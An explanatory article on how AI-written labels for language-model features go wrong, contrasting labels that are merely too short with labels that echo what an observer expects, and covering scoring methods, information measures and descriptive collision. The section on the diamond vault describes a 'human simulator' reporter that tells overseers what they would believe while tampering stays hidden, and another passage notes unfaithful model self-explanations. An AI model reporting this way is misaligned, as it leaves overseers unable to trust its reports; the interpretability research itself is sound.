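# Compressed Labels and Expected Labels: Two Ways a Description of a Neural Network Feature Can Be Wrong

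## Features, labels and where the human simulator idea comes from

A language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Much research on how these models work begins by labeling the parts of the network that produce the numbers. A single model can have hundreds of thousands of such parts, too many to label by hand, so since 2023 researchers have had other language models write short labels in ordinary English. A label can be wrong because a few words cannot describe everything the part does, or because the model that wrote it put down what anyone would expect such a part to do.

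Labels for one part of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, have had both faults. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) prints a sample of the texts that activate this part. Nearly all contain the letters "buff", in references to Buffy the vampire slayer, the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a buffet, Civil War buffs, a council that rebuffs a mayor, and many kinds of buffer. Paulo and colleagues had a language model label the part twice. Given only the texts that activated it most strongly, almost all about buffers, the model wrote "the concept of a buffer", meaning something that separates or shields one thing from another. Given a wider sample, it wrote of words for "spatial or temporal separation", such as buffers, zones and cushions, or colloquialisms such as "buff" and "Buffy".

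The wider label is too broad. Someone who relied on it would expect the feature to respond to any gap or boundary, but still wouldn't expect it to respond to a goalkeeper. The buffer label is neater, but it names a concept, while the texts mostly share a spelling. (The spelling doesn't account for every text, since one is about cushioning the blow of a retirement.) Most people would expect a word like "buffer" to point to a concept, and the texts shown to the model contained little evidence against this. Nobody can tell from the label alone whether it came from that expectation or from the model being shown too little.

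### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. A neuron is one position in this list. Researchers say that a neuron is active, or fires, on a token when the number at its position is above zero.

Many neurons fire in contexts that have little to do with one another, which makes them hard to sum up. That is the usual reason for adding a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If x is the list of activations on one token, the SAE computes

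f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W, b and c hold numbers learned in training, and each v is one direction in the dictionary. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, give the basic training objective, which is to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) as small as possible. The squared term rewards an accurate copy of x. The sum penalises activity, so that most of the f's end up at zero, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Each f is an SAE feature, and its value on a token is its activation there. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, work with an SAE that turns 3,584 activations in one layer of Gemma 2 9B into 16,384 features, of which typically fewer than one in a hundred are active at once.

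The "buff" part is an SAE feature. The word "feature" also covers neurons, because the labelling process treats the two alike. Each is a number that is high on some tokens and low on others.

### How a model writes a label and another model scores it

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI devised the process that most later work follows. They applied it in 2023 to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the steps:

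1. Run GPT-2 XL over 50,000 texts, record the neuron's activations, and keep the 20 texts on which it fires most strongly.
2. Show these texts and activations, the evidence set, to a second language model, the explainer, and ask it for a short description of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give the description to a scorer, a model that does not see the true activations, and have it predict the activation on each token of some texts.
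4. Compare the predictions with the truth.

GPT-4 served as both explainer and scorer. The comparison in step 4 is called simulation scoring because the scorer simulates the neuron. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 when they are unrelated. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bills and colleagues computed it over ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random.

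OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, covers labels for all 307,200 neurons in the model. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700 that scored 0.8 or more. The vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI included two possible reasons in its list of limitations. A neuron may do too much for a short description to cover, or it may track something people have no word for. The first problem leads to a compressed label, which is true but incomplete. The second encourages an expected label, because the explainer has to use a familiar idea instead.

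Simulation is expensive because the scorer must produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with yes-or-no questions that cost at most a fifth as much. In detection, the scorer reads the label and a handful of whole texts, then decides which texts the feature fires on. For a label about American football positions, particularly "tight end", it should accept a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature fires on the marked tokens. For the same label, it should accept marks around "tight end" and reject a mark around "about" in a sentence on line coaches.

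Both methods treat a label as a rule for sorting texts, and the rule can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind detection and fuzzing, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A scorer using the label "the word stop" will catch every true case but also raise many false alarms. If the label is "stop after don't", the scorer will raise no false alarms but will miss every case where "stop" follows "won't".

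On the "buff" feature, the label about separation and colloquialisms scored far higher than the buffer label. The share of correct answers was 0.93 against 0.74 in detection, and 0.95 against 0.80 in fuzzing. The ranking makes sense, because the buffer label gives a scorer no reason to accept Buffy. But 0.93 is a high score for a label that never mentions the spelling. Presumably a scorer that reads "buff, buffs, or Buffy" can infer the spelling pattern.

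Explainers and scorers have changed since 2023, but the process has not changed much. One model writes a label, and another model (sometimes the same one) scores it. Kim and colleagues use three explainers, from Meta, OpenAI and Google, and score their labels by fuzzing, detection and a measure of similarity in meaning. They also point out that no feature comes with a correct label to compare against.

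### The diamond in the vault

Before Bills and colleagues labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had described the problem of checking a machine's account when nobody knows the right answer. Their report from the Alignment Research Center, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that has a diamond inside.

An AI system runs the vault's defences. It relies on a predictor, which takes in what the camera shows and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted video, and the system carries out plans whose outcomes look good to them. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal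 state to predict the video correctly, even though the tampering isn't visible in the video.

The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, an extra piece of network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The designers train it on situations simple enough for a human labeller to answer the questions confidently, and hope it will still answer truthfully in harder ones.

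Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's location and picks the phrase that covers it. A human simulator extracts only the video and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

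| Situation | Labeller | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training: diamond in place | "Safe" | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| In training: clumsy theft in plain view | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| In training: theft that the labeller misses | "Safe" | "Gone" | "Safe" |
| In use: theft behind a doctored camera | Nobody to ask | "Gone" | "Safe" |

When the labeller is right, the two reporters give the same answers and so score the same in training. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which of them training would produce. When the labeller makes a mistake, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake. The difference that matters appears only after training, in the last row. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a later contest for solutions, reduces the problem to two worlds with the same camera picture, one where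 the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds.

### From the vault to the label

The problem carries over to labels if the feature takes the place of the predictor's internal state, the explainer that of the reporter, and the evidence set that of the camera picture. An explainer acting as a direct translator would describe whatever makes the feature fire, however odd, while one acting as a human simulator would describe what a person looking through the texts would take the feature to be about. If the feature fires on exactly what that person would guess, both would write the same label.

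They differ on features that behave less tidily. Huang and colleagues tested a GPT-2 neuron with the label "days of the week" and a simulation score of at least 0.8. It fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries. Anyone who saw the neuron fire on a few weekday names would probably guess the same label. An explainer with limited space might also choose it as a fair approximation.

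The analogy is loose in several places. The vault argument depends on training. The human simulator is a danger because the reporter learns from human answers, and either kind of reporter would fit them. Most explainers never go through such training. Paulo and colleagues prompt Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with 40 texts, a few worked examples and an instruction to be concise. It is not rewarded for agreeing with a person about the feature. If it still writes expected labels, the cause must be something else, either patterns it learned from ordinary text or the choice of texts in the prompt.

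Some newer explainers do learn from labels. He and colleagues feed a feature's direction directly into a language model, which they first train to copy labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions. As in the vault example, a model trained this way will reproduce the labeller's mistakes, although here the labeller is another language model, GPT-4o mini. In the second stage, the explainer proposes several labels for a feature, another model writes texts to fit each one, and further training favours labels whose texts make the feature fire.

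Anyone who has the model can test a feature's label by typing in a new sentence and reading off the activation. GPT-5 had labelled one feature of Llama 3.1 8B as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", and He and colleagues tried it on a sentence full of them. The activation was zero. A sentence listing made-up film titles containing the word "Hates" brought it to 12.44, about four times the highest value on Neuronpedia's record. They picked this case to show their method at its best, but it does show that testing can expose an expected label. A doctored camera picture in the vault would stay hidden, because nobody there can see past the camera.

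A feature also differs from a belief because it isn't true or false. What the predictor represents about the diamond can be true or false, and the question put to the reporter has one right answer. The "buff" feature firing on a goalkeeper's name is not a claim about goalkeepers, and several differently worded labels could describe the feature equally well. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the study, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Labels share that difficulty whenever a feature follows a pattern that people have no word for. The human simulator idea therefore applies to labels as a description of one way they can go wrong, which is by giving an observer's likely opinion instead of what the network does. The argument that training will tend to produce a human simulator applies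 only to explainers that learn by copying labels.

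## What separates a compressed label from an expected one

An explainer can write the same label for different reasons. It may write "plural nouns" because that is the most informative description that fits into two words, or because it is the first thing anyone would think of on seeing a page of sentences full of plural nouns. We can say the explainer has a different aim in each case, meaning only that its labels tend to minimize or maximize a different quantity, whether or not it intends to.

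### Two definitions

The writer of a compressed label tries to help a reader predict the feature. Let a(x) be the feature's activation on a text x, and let â(x, ℓ) be the activation that a reader would predict on x after reading only the label ℓ. With at most R words, the smallest gap the writer can achieve is

D(R) = min E[ d( a(x), â(x, ℓ) ) ], over all labels ℓ with |ℓ| ≤ R

Here |ℓ| is the number of words in the label. The function d turns a true and a predicted activation into a penalty, which is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. E is the average over all the texts on which people will rely on the label, usually far more than the evidence set contains. A compressed label is one whose gap comes close to D(R), so that its remaining errors are mostly due to a lack of words. (The activations record which texts make the feature fire. What the feature then does to the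 model's output is a separate matter.)

This is a rate-distortion problem, a type that dates to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on communication. The rate is the length of a shortened message, and the distortion is the accuracy lost by shortening it. Researchers have framed other questions about neural networks the same way. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) looks for the smallest part of an input that keeps a network's output close to the original, and proves that no method can systematically find a part much smaller than the whole. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies the idea to SAEs, trading the length of a mathematical description against its accuracy. Searching for a label is a different task, but an explainer probably won't find the exact minimum there either.

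The predictions â come from a reader, and readers infer things the label does not state. In the experiments in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants understood what an explanation stated but had trouble noticing what it left open. From a chart of how much a model relied on each input variable, they also inferred whether each variable had pushed the prediction up or down, which the chart did not show. Someone who reads "plural nouns" may likewise assume that the feature fires on all of them, so an omission can mislead even when every word of the label is true.

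An expected label is the label ℓ that maximises A(ℓ, S), where S is the evidence set and A is how strongly an observer who has looked at S would approve of ℓ. The label depends only on the activations in S, so two features with the same evidence set get the same expected label, even if they behave differently on other texts. The human simulator likewise gives the same answer in two worlds with the same camera picture.

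One difficulty with this definition is that an explainer trying to compress also knows the feature only through S, so it too would give both features the same label. The difference is that the explainer uses the texts in S as a sample to estimate what the feature does on other texts, while an observer may approve of a label after a glance. A very careful observer, who checked every candidate label against every text and considered how it would do on new ones, would approve of the same labels that a good compressor would choose. The two definitions differ only because real observers are less careful.

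One common way to test a description is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. This test is lenient. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that it amounts to measuring recall, the share of the firing inputs that the description covers. In their example, a neuron fires on pictures of dogs and cats but doesn't fire on a bear or a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both get perfect recall, because raters are asked only about the pictures that make the neuron fire.

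### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make a similar distinction for explanations of a model's decisions. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They give the example of a component that learns to write explanations by copying human ones, which can make its explanations plausible but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. They also argue that human judgement can't test faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who reads a model's prediction about reoffending.

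Jacovi and Goldberg point out that every explanation approximates the model and loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. In those terms, a compressed label is imperfect but about as faithful as its length allows.

A plausible label is not necessarily an expected one, since "plural nouns in algebra" might convince everybody and also be accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that plausibility is better understood as an incentive of the explainer than as a property of the explanation. They imagine a film review that calls a documentary about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. A classifier could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" but highlight "disappointed", having learned its highlights from people who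 would avoid giving the other reason. The highlighted word doesn't reveal this, so someone would have to replace "Iran" with "Hawaii" and check whether the classification changes.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the same point about language models that explain their own answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They told GPT-5.2 about a car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

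Mayne and colleagues take an explanation to be faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs, which is close to the gap in the formula. Their measure is

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means it made the predictions worse. Across 18 models the values ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, although between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five of the predicting models to the wrong answer. The subtraction would be useful for feature labels too, because a reader has some idea of what a feature might do before seeing any label, and only the improvement on that idea comes from the label. A label that leaves things out should bring a small improvement, while one that includes false claims could bring the value below zero.

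A description can also be compressed in one clause and expected in the next. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss text written by a verbalizer, a language model that takes an activation vector as input and describes it. A second model tries to rebuild the vector from the description, and training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. They imagine a description that mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second model may be able to rebuild the vector from the list of words alone, in which case the description would score just as well if the claim about softening bad news were false or missing. Feature labels often have several clauses too, so it makes sense to apply the two definitions to each clause separately.

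### An invented feature

Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 texts. All 100 contain plural nouns, and 95 of them are about algebra, with phrases like "the roots of both equations". One explainer writes "plural nouns" and, when allowed more words, "plural nouns in algebra". Another notices the equations and writes "mathematical reasoning" and, when allowed more words, "step-by-step mathematical reasoning in proofs". Many of the texts are exercise headings and lists of topics that contain no reasoning, though most people who glanced at them would accept the second explainer's description.

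| Label | Texts it covers | Firing texts among them | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Plural nouns" | 2,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| "Plural nouns in algebra" | 120 | 95 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| "Mathematical reasoning" | 150 | 30 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| "Step-by-step mathematical reasoning in proofs" | 80 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

F1 is twice the number of firing texts that the label covers, divided by the number of texts the label covers plus the number on which the feature fires. For "plural nouns" this is 200 / 2,100. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of firing texts that the label covers and the share of silent texts that it leaves out. "Plural nouns" covers every firing text and leaves out 8,000 of the 9,900 silent ones, which gives (1 + 0.81) / 2.

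Adding "in algebra" removes 1,875 of the 1,900 false alarms and loses only five firing texts. By contrast, the words added to "mathematical reasoning" reduce the texts covered from 150 to 80 and the firing texts among them from 30 to 16. One covered text in five is a firing text both before and after the addition, so the extra words make the label more specific without adding any information about the feature.

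D(R) can never rise as R grows, because a writer allowed more words can leave them unused. If 1 − F1 is used as the average penalty, a writer minimising it would not have replaced a label scoring 0.24 with one scoring 0.18. Real explainers are not perfect minimisers, so one such fall in F1 could be an accident, but falls across many features would be harder to explain that way.

The scores of the short labels don't settle the matter. "Mathematical reasoning" scores higher than "plural nouns" on F1 (0.24 against 0.10) but much lower on balanced accuracy (0.64 against 0.90). There are good reasons to prefer F1 here. Oikarinen and colleagues took correct labels and doubled the number of inputs they covered by adding inputs at random, which ought to lower any sensible score. F1 fell for 99.8 per cent of neurons, but balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54 per cent. Balanced accuracy penalises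 broad labels too little when a feature seldom fires, because even 1,900 false alarms are a modest share of the 9,900 texts where the feature doesn't fire. Counting mistakes would be worse still, because a label that read "never fires" would make 100 mistakes, fewer than either of the short labels.

So the sounder measure scores the expected label higher. The measure is suitable for its purpose, which is to show how far a label is from the feature's activity, but it can't show how the label came to be wrong. Comparing labels of several lengths helps with that, much as *Explaining Explanations* (2018) recommends judging explanation methods along the whole curve from the simplest description to the most complete.

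Overbroad labels like "plural nouns" do occur in practice. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report a "don't stop" neuron from the 2023 OpenAI project for which a label covering every "stop" scored highly. They expect this problem to become more severe as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. Adding a word or two would fix the label, as one would expect if it was merely too short. But an explainer might have produced the same label by relying only on the word marked as active, "stop", and ignoring the words before it.

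### Why a good compressor also has expectations

The main objection to the distinction is that every good compressor relies on expectations. Common concepts have short names because people need them often, and an explainer that has to be brief should try those names first. If most features that fire on some plural nouns fire on all of them, then "plural nouns" is a sensible guess. On this view, an expected label is just a compressed label from an explainer that had strong beliefs before it saw the evidence.

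The reply is that a prior gives way to evidence at a rate that can be calculated. Bayes' rule says that

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio of each example

Suppose the explainer's prior makes "plural nouns" nine times as likely as "plural nouns in algebra", and it is then given a firing text about algebra. If the feature fired on all plural nouns, about 6 per cent of its firing texts would be about algebra, since 120 of the 2,000 texts with plural nouns are. If it fired on plural nouns in algebra, about 95 per cent would be. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.06, or about 16. One algebra text therefore makes the narrower label slightly more likely than the broad one, and two make it about 28 times as likely. Six would outweigh a prior of a million to one against it. Evidence sets often contain 20 texts or more, so if all of them are about algebra and the label has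 room for two more words, hardly any prior could justify keeping the broad label.

Psychologists call the underlying rule the size principle. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a game in which a program prints numbers up to 100 and players guess its rule. If the rule covers |h| numbers and the program picks among them at random, the chance of any particular n numbers is 1/|h|ⁿ. Suppose it prints 2, 16 and 4, which fit both "even numbers" and "powers of two". There are 50 even numbers and 7 powers of two in the range, so these three numbers are (50/7)³, or about 364, times as likely if the rule is "powers of two". If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a strange coincidence that all three were powers of two.

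People playing this game prefer the narrower rule, and more strongly as they see more examples. Padmanabhan and colleagues found little sign of this in five language models, including GPT-4o, when they simply asked whether the program would also print another number. Llama 3 8B answered yes 85 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for people. When the prompt listed the properties of each number, GPT-4o behaved much as people do. These models are now old, but the result suggests that a label might also stay broad because the narrower one was never among the explainer's candidates, in which case no amount of evidence could favour it. *Word learning as category formation* notes that Bayesian accounts of how people learn words assume a learner who already has the possible meanings to choose from.

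"Plural nouns" and "mathematical reasoning" also differ in what it would take to refute them. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, set out the possible relations between a guess and the true rule. Applied to labels, they work like this:

- If the label is too narrow, a firing text outside it will refute it.
- If the label is too broad, only a silent text inside it will refute it.
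- If the label and the feature partly overlap, either kind of text will do.

Firing texts alone can therefore make "plural nouns" very unlikely but can't strictly refute it, though the silent tokens within those texts may help a little. The firing texts are stronger evidence against "mathematical reasoning", because 70 of the 100 contain no reasoning. In a random sample of 20, an explainer would see about 14 with no reasoning.

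An expected label stays the same when the explainer sees contrary evidence. If the explainer still writes "mathematical reasoning" after reading texts that don't fit that label, its label no longer depends on the evidence in the way a compressor's would. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since a strong enough prior can keep a label unchanged through a few contrary texts, but each further text makes that explanation less credible.

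Language models vary in how much they look for contrary evidence when they can choose their own tests. Bertolazzi and colleagues had twelve models play a guessing game in which the first three items suggested too narrow a rule, such as vertebrates when the rule was animals. GPT-5.2-Chat, which found the rule in 75 per cent of games, used only 27 per cent of its tests to look for confirmation. Models without extended reasoning used 66 to 82 per cent of their tests that way, and the best of them found the rule in 41 per cent of games. Most explainers can't choose their own texts, though, so for them the contents of the evidence set are more important.

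### Thin evidence and incoherent features

The Bayes' rule calculation assumed that the firing texts were a random sample. But evidence sets often contain only the texts with the highest activations, which may show only part of what the feature does. An explainer could draw the right conclusion from these texts and still write a bad label.

This may be what happened with the "buff" feature, whose first label, "the concept of a buffer", reasonably described the texts it was based on. With a wider sample, the explainer added "buff" and "Buffy", so it had probably omitted them earlier because the first sample was too limited. But the new label still began with spatial or temporal separation, even though some texts in the wider sample involved no separation, so that part looks more like an expectation.

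Other labels fail because the feature has no coherent pattern to describe. Kim and colleagues separate failures of the explainer from failures of the SAE. The explainer may miss a pattern in the spelling or form of the words, or in their topic or tone. The SAE may produce a feature that fires on a jumble of unrelated texts, or may split one concept between two features with no meaningful boundary between them. Their examples of pairs to check for such a split include two features that both fire on tokens beginning with "sta". If the split is arbitrary, the label "tokens beginning with 'sta'" describes the two features well only when they are taken together, and no short rewording can fix that.

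An explainer asked to label an incoherent feature will usually write something anyway. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many plausible stories can fit any behaviour after the fact, which makes explanations in ordinary language especially prone to false positives. The label may then look just like an expected one, because it states a familiar idea that the feature doesn't follow. The difference is that an incoherent feature has no better short label.

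Comparing explainers helps to some extent. Kim and colleagues treat a feature as incoherent when people see no pattern in its texts and three explainers don't agree on one either. Explainers have different priors, so a label they all write independently is more likely to reflect the feature. But the explainers may also agree because they share a bias, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

### Features that people have no word for

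The hardest features to classify follow a regular pattern that people have no word for. The GPT-2 neuron labelled "days of the week" might be one. It fired in the music class example but not in the groceries one, and if some pattern separates the two, that pattern probably has no common name.

An explainer limited to four words would write "days of the week" if it were compressing, because no other familiar phrase comes as close. It would write the same label if it were following an observer's expectations, because an observer would notice the weekday names. Even the direct translator in the vault example has to choose the nearest human phrase for the diamond's position. At this length, we can't determine from a label's wording which process produced it.

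Giving the explainer more words may show whether a label is compressed or expected. An explainer that was compressing would start listing conditions and exceptions, perhaps that the neuron responds more to lessons than to shopping, and these should improve predictions on new texts. One that was following expectations would be more likely to elaborate on the familiar idea and write about calendars and schedules. But if the real pattern takes hundreds of words to describe, the first ten extra words may not help much, and a compressed label would still look like an expected one at that length.

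In that case it could help to replace the label with a few dozen example texts, some that activate the feature and some that don't. If a reader predicts the feature better from these examples than from any label of reasonable length, there is a pattern that ordinary vocabulary doesn't capture. If the examples don't help either, the feature is more likely to be incoherent. This test could show that a word is missing, but not whether the explainer chose "days of the week" as the best available approximation or as the obvious guess, a question that may have no answer for a single short label.

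### What each cause predicts

Researchers with several labels per feature can change one condition at a time and measure the effect on texts the explainer has not seen. The table shows the expected result if each cause acted alone. In practice, more than one cause may affect a label.

| Cause of error | Omission or invention | Direction of error | More words | More evidence | Another explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
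| Too few words (compressed label) | Omission | Mostly too broad or mostly too narrow | Error shrinks | Little change at the same length | Similar label, if it is equally capable |
| Observer's expectations (expected label) | Often invention | Often too broad and too narrow at once | Error stays or grows | Label stays, even against contrary texts | Label changes only if the expectations differ |
| Thin evidence set | Either | Depends on which texts are missing | Little help, and may describe accidents of the sample | Label changes and error shrinks | Similar label where the texts point one way, otherwise varied guesses |
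| No coherent pattern in the feature | Invention | Too broad and too narrow at once | Little help, short of listing cases | Label may keep changing, but error does not shrink | Labels disagree, unless the explainers share a bias |

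## How short labels lose information

A label can be true and still leave out most of what a feature does. It may fit several similar features equally well, or omit the context in which the feature fires. It may describe only the strongest activations, leave out an exception, or name one meaning of a feature that has several. Researchers have measured most of these losses, but very few have checked whether longer labels reduce them.

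### One label for a hundred features

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalyses the labels that experts wrote for 722 SAE features in an earlier project on tracing how two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, compute. The labels average three words, and there are only 235 different ones. "Plural nouns" is the label for 101 features, across 18 combinations of layer and component, and "plural animate nouns" is the label for another 36. In all, 593 features share their label with at least one other, which McCann calls descriptive collision.

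Some of this sharing may be harmless, since a model could well track plural nouns in several layers, and the same label would be right each time. But the experts' optional notes show that features with the same label often differ. One "plural nouns" feature fires in algebra, another in scientific writing and code. Other notes mention several languages, nouns that are mainly the object of a preposition, or a feature that predicts "are" and "were".

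Only 70 features have a note, and 39 of those notes contain a qualifier such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". In those 39 cases the writer knew more than they put in the label, so the labels are compressed. Nobody knows how many of the other 652 labels needed a similar note.

### What the missing 2.85 bits mean

McCann measures the loss by asking how well a label identifies its feature. Suppose someone picks one of N features at random and tells a colleague only its label. Before hearing the label, the colleague has N equally likely candidates, an uncertainty of log₂ N bits. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question that halves the candidates.) If nₐ features share the label a, hearing it leaves nₐ candidates, or log₂ nₐ bits. The colleague hears that label with probability nₐ/N, so the average uncertainty that remains is

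H(F | A) = Σ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

where F is the feature, A is its label and the sum runs over all the different labels. Subtracting this from the starting uncertainty gives the mutual information between feature and label:

I(F; A) = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

For 722 features, the starting uncertainty about which one a label describes is log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits. The label "plural nouns" applies to 101 of them, so it leaves log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits. Weighted by the share of features with that label, this adds 0.93 bits to the average uncertainty that remains once the label is known. The 129 features with a label of their own add nothing. The average across all 722 features is 2.85 bits, so the labels carry 6.65 of the original 9.50 bits, or 70 per cent.

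Since 2 to the power 2.85 is about 7.2, a label leaves on average as much doubt as a choice among about seven equally likely features. The logarithm reduces the effect of the largest groups. A feature picked at random shares its label with an arithmetic mean of about 20 others, because so many features are labeled "plural nouns".

McCann's argument that short labels must collide, because there are far fewer of them than features, is only partly right. If the experts had used their 235 labels equally often, the labels would have carried log₂ 235, or 7.88 bits. Having too few different labels lost 1.62 bits, and using some labels much more than others lost another 1.23. The three-word limit didn't force either loss. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives a billion three-word strings, and if one in a thousand made sense, there would still be a million labels to choose from. The experts kept returning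 to a small stock of grammatical terms. Some features may need more than three words for a label that is both true and unique, but the count of repeats can't show how many.

The 2.85 bits measure how well the labels identify features, so they don't estimate how badly a reader would predict these features. Two features in neighbouring layers might fire on almost the same words, and one label could then predict both very well without distinguishing them. A false label would count as perfect identification if no other feature had it.

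McCann counted only exact repeats, so "plural nouns", "plural NPs" (noun phrases) and "plural subjects" count as three different labels, and the overlap in meaning must be larger than the reported figures. McCann expects labels written by language models to repeat at least as often, but has not measured this. Exact repeats might be rarer among them only because language models write longer labels and vary their wording, so a fair comparison would have to count labels that mean the same thing.

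### A score for telling neighbours apart

The usual detection score can't reveal a collision, because the scorer considers one feature at a time. If two features have the same label and fire on the same test texts, they get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares each feature with its closest neighbours:

1. Run the model over a large set of texts and record which features fire on each.
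2. For the feature f, find the eight features whose firing texts overlap most with its own. The overlap is the number of texts on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.
3. For each neighbour g, draw four pairs of texts. One text in each pair makes f fire but not g, and the other makes g fire but not f.
4. Give a judge model the label of f and ask how likely f is to fire on each text.
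5. Count how often the judge gives the higher probability to the text on which f really fires, and average over the neighbours.

Suppose f fires on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in recipes. The label "plural nouns" fits both texts in every pair, so the judge can only guess, and the score for f and g will be near 0.5. The label "plural nouns in algebra" should bring the score close to 1. The procedure takes about 32 times as much compute as an ordinary detection score. McCann has not yet run it on real features.

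A proposal that needs less computation is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the label. That would cut the score of "plural nouns" by a factor of 101, but anyone could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural" instead. The discrimination score is harder to cheat, but it doesn't identify the cause of a bad label, because an irrelevant label would also leave the judge guessing. A score well below 0.5 would be more informative, since it would mean that the label describes the neighbour better than it describes the feature itself.

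### Missing contexts, exceptions and meanings

A short label sometimes omits most of what a feature responds to. Neuronpedia describes one feature as web development instructions, although it fires on text about Dart, a programming language. He et al. had a model write texts to fit that label, and none of them activated the feature. The label isn't exactly false, since people do build websites with Dart. But adding "Dart" would have helped a great deal, because so few texts about web development mention the language that a reader who expected the feature to fire on them would nearly always be wrong.

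A longer label can't supply context that was missing from the explainer's input. Paulo and colleagues give their explainer 32-token snippets, and they expect it to do poorly on features that depend on a longer stretch of text.

Exceptions are easy to lose because a label that ignores them is still mostly right. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) studied a neuron in an image model that an earlier method had labelled "bullring". Their method, which combines concepts with "and", "or" and "not", produced a longer label that listed volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields. "Sports fields" would be a much better short label than "bullring", but it would still leave out the exception for football fields.

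Nobody has a complete list of exceptions to check a real network's labels against. Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in a benchmark called FIND by writing the functions themselves, so they knew the right description of each one. Their explainers included an agent, a language model that could choose inputs, run the function on them and revise its description. The descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details. The agent failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately, and it often overlooked parts of the input range where a function was noisy or irregular. It could have tested any input, so it either didn't test those parts or left the details out of its description.

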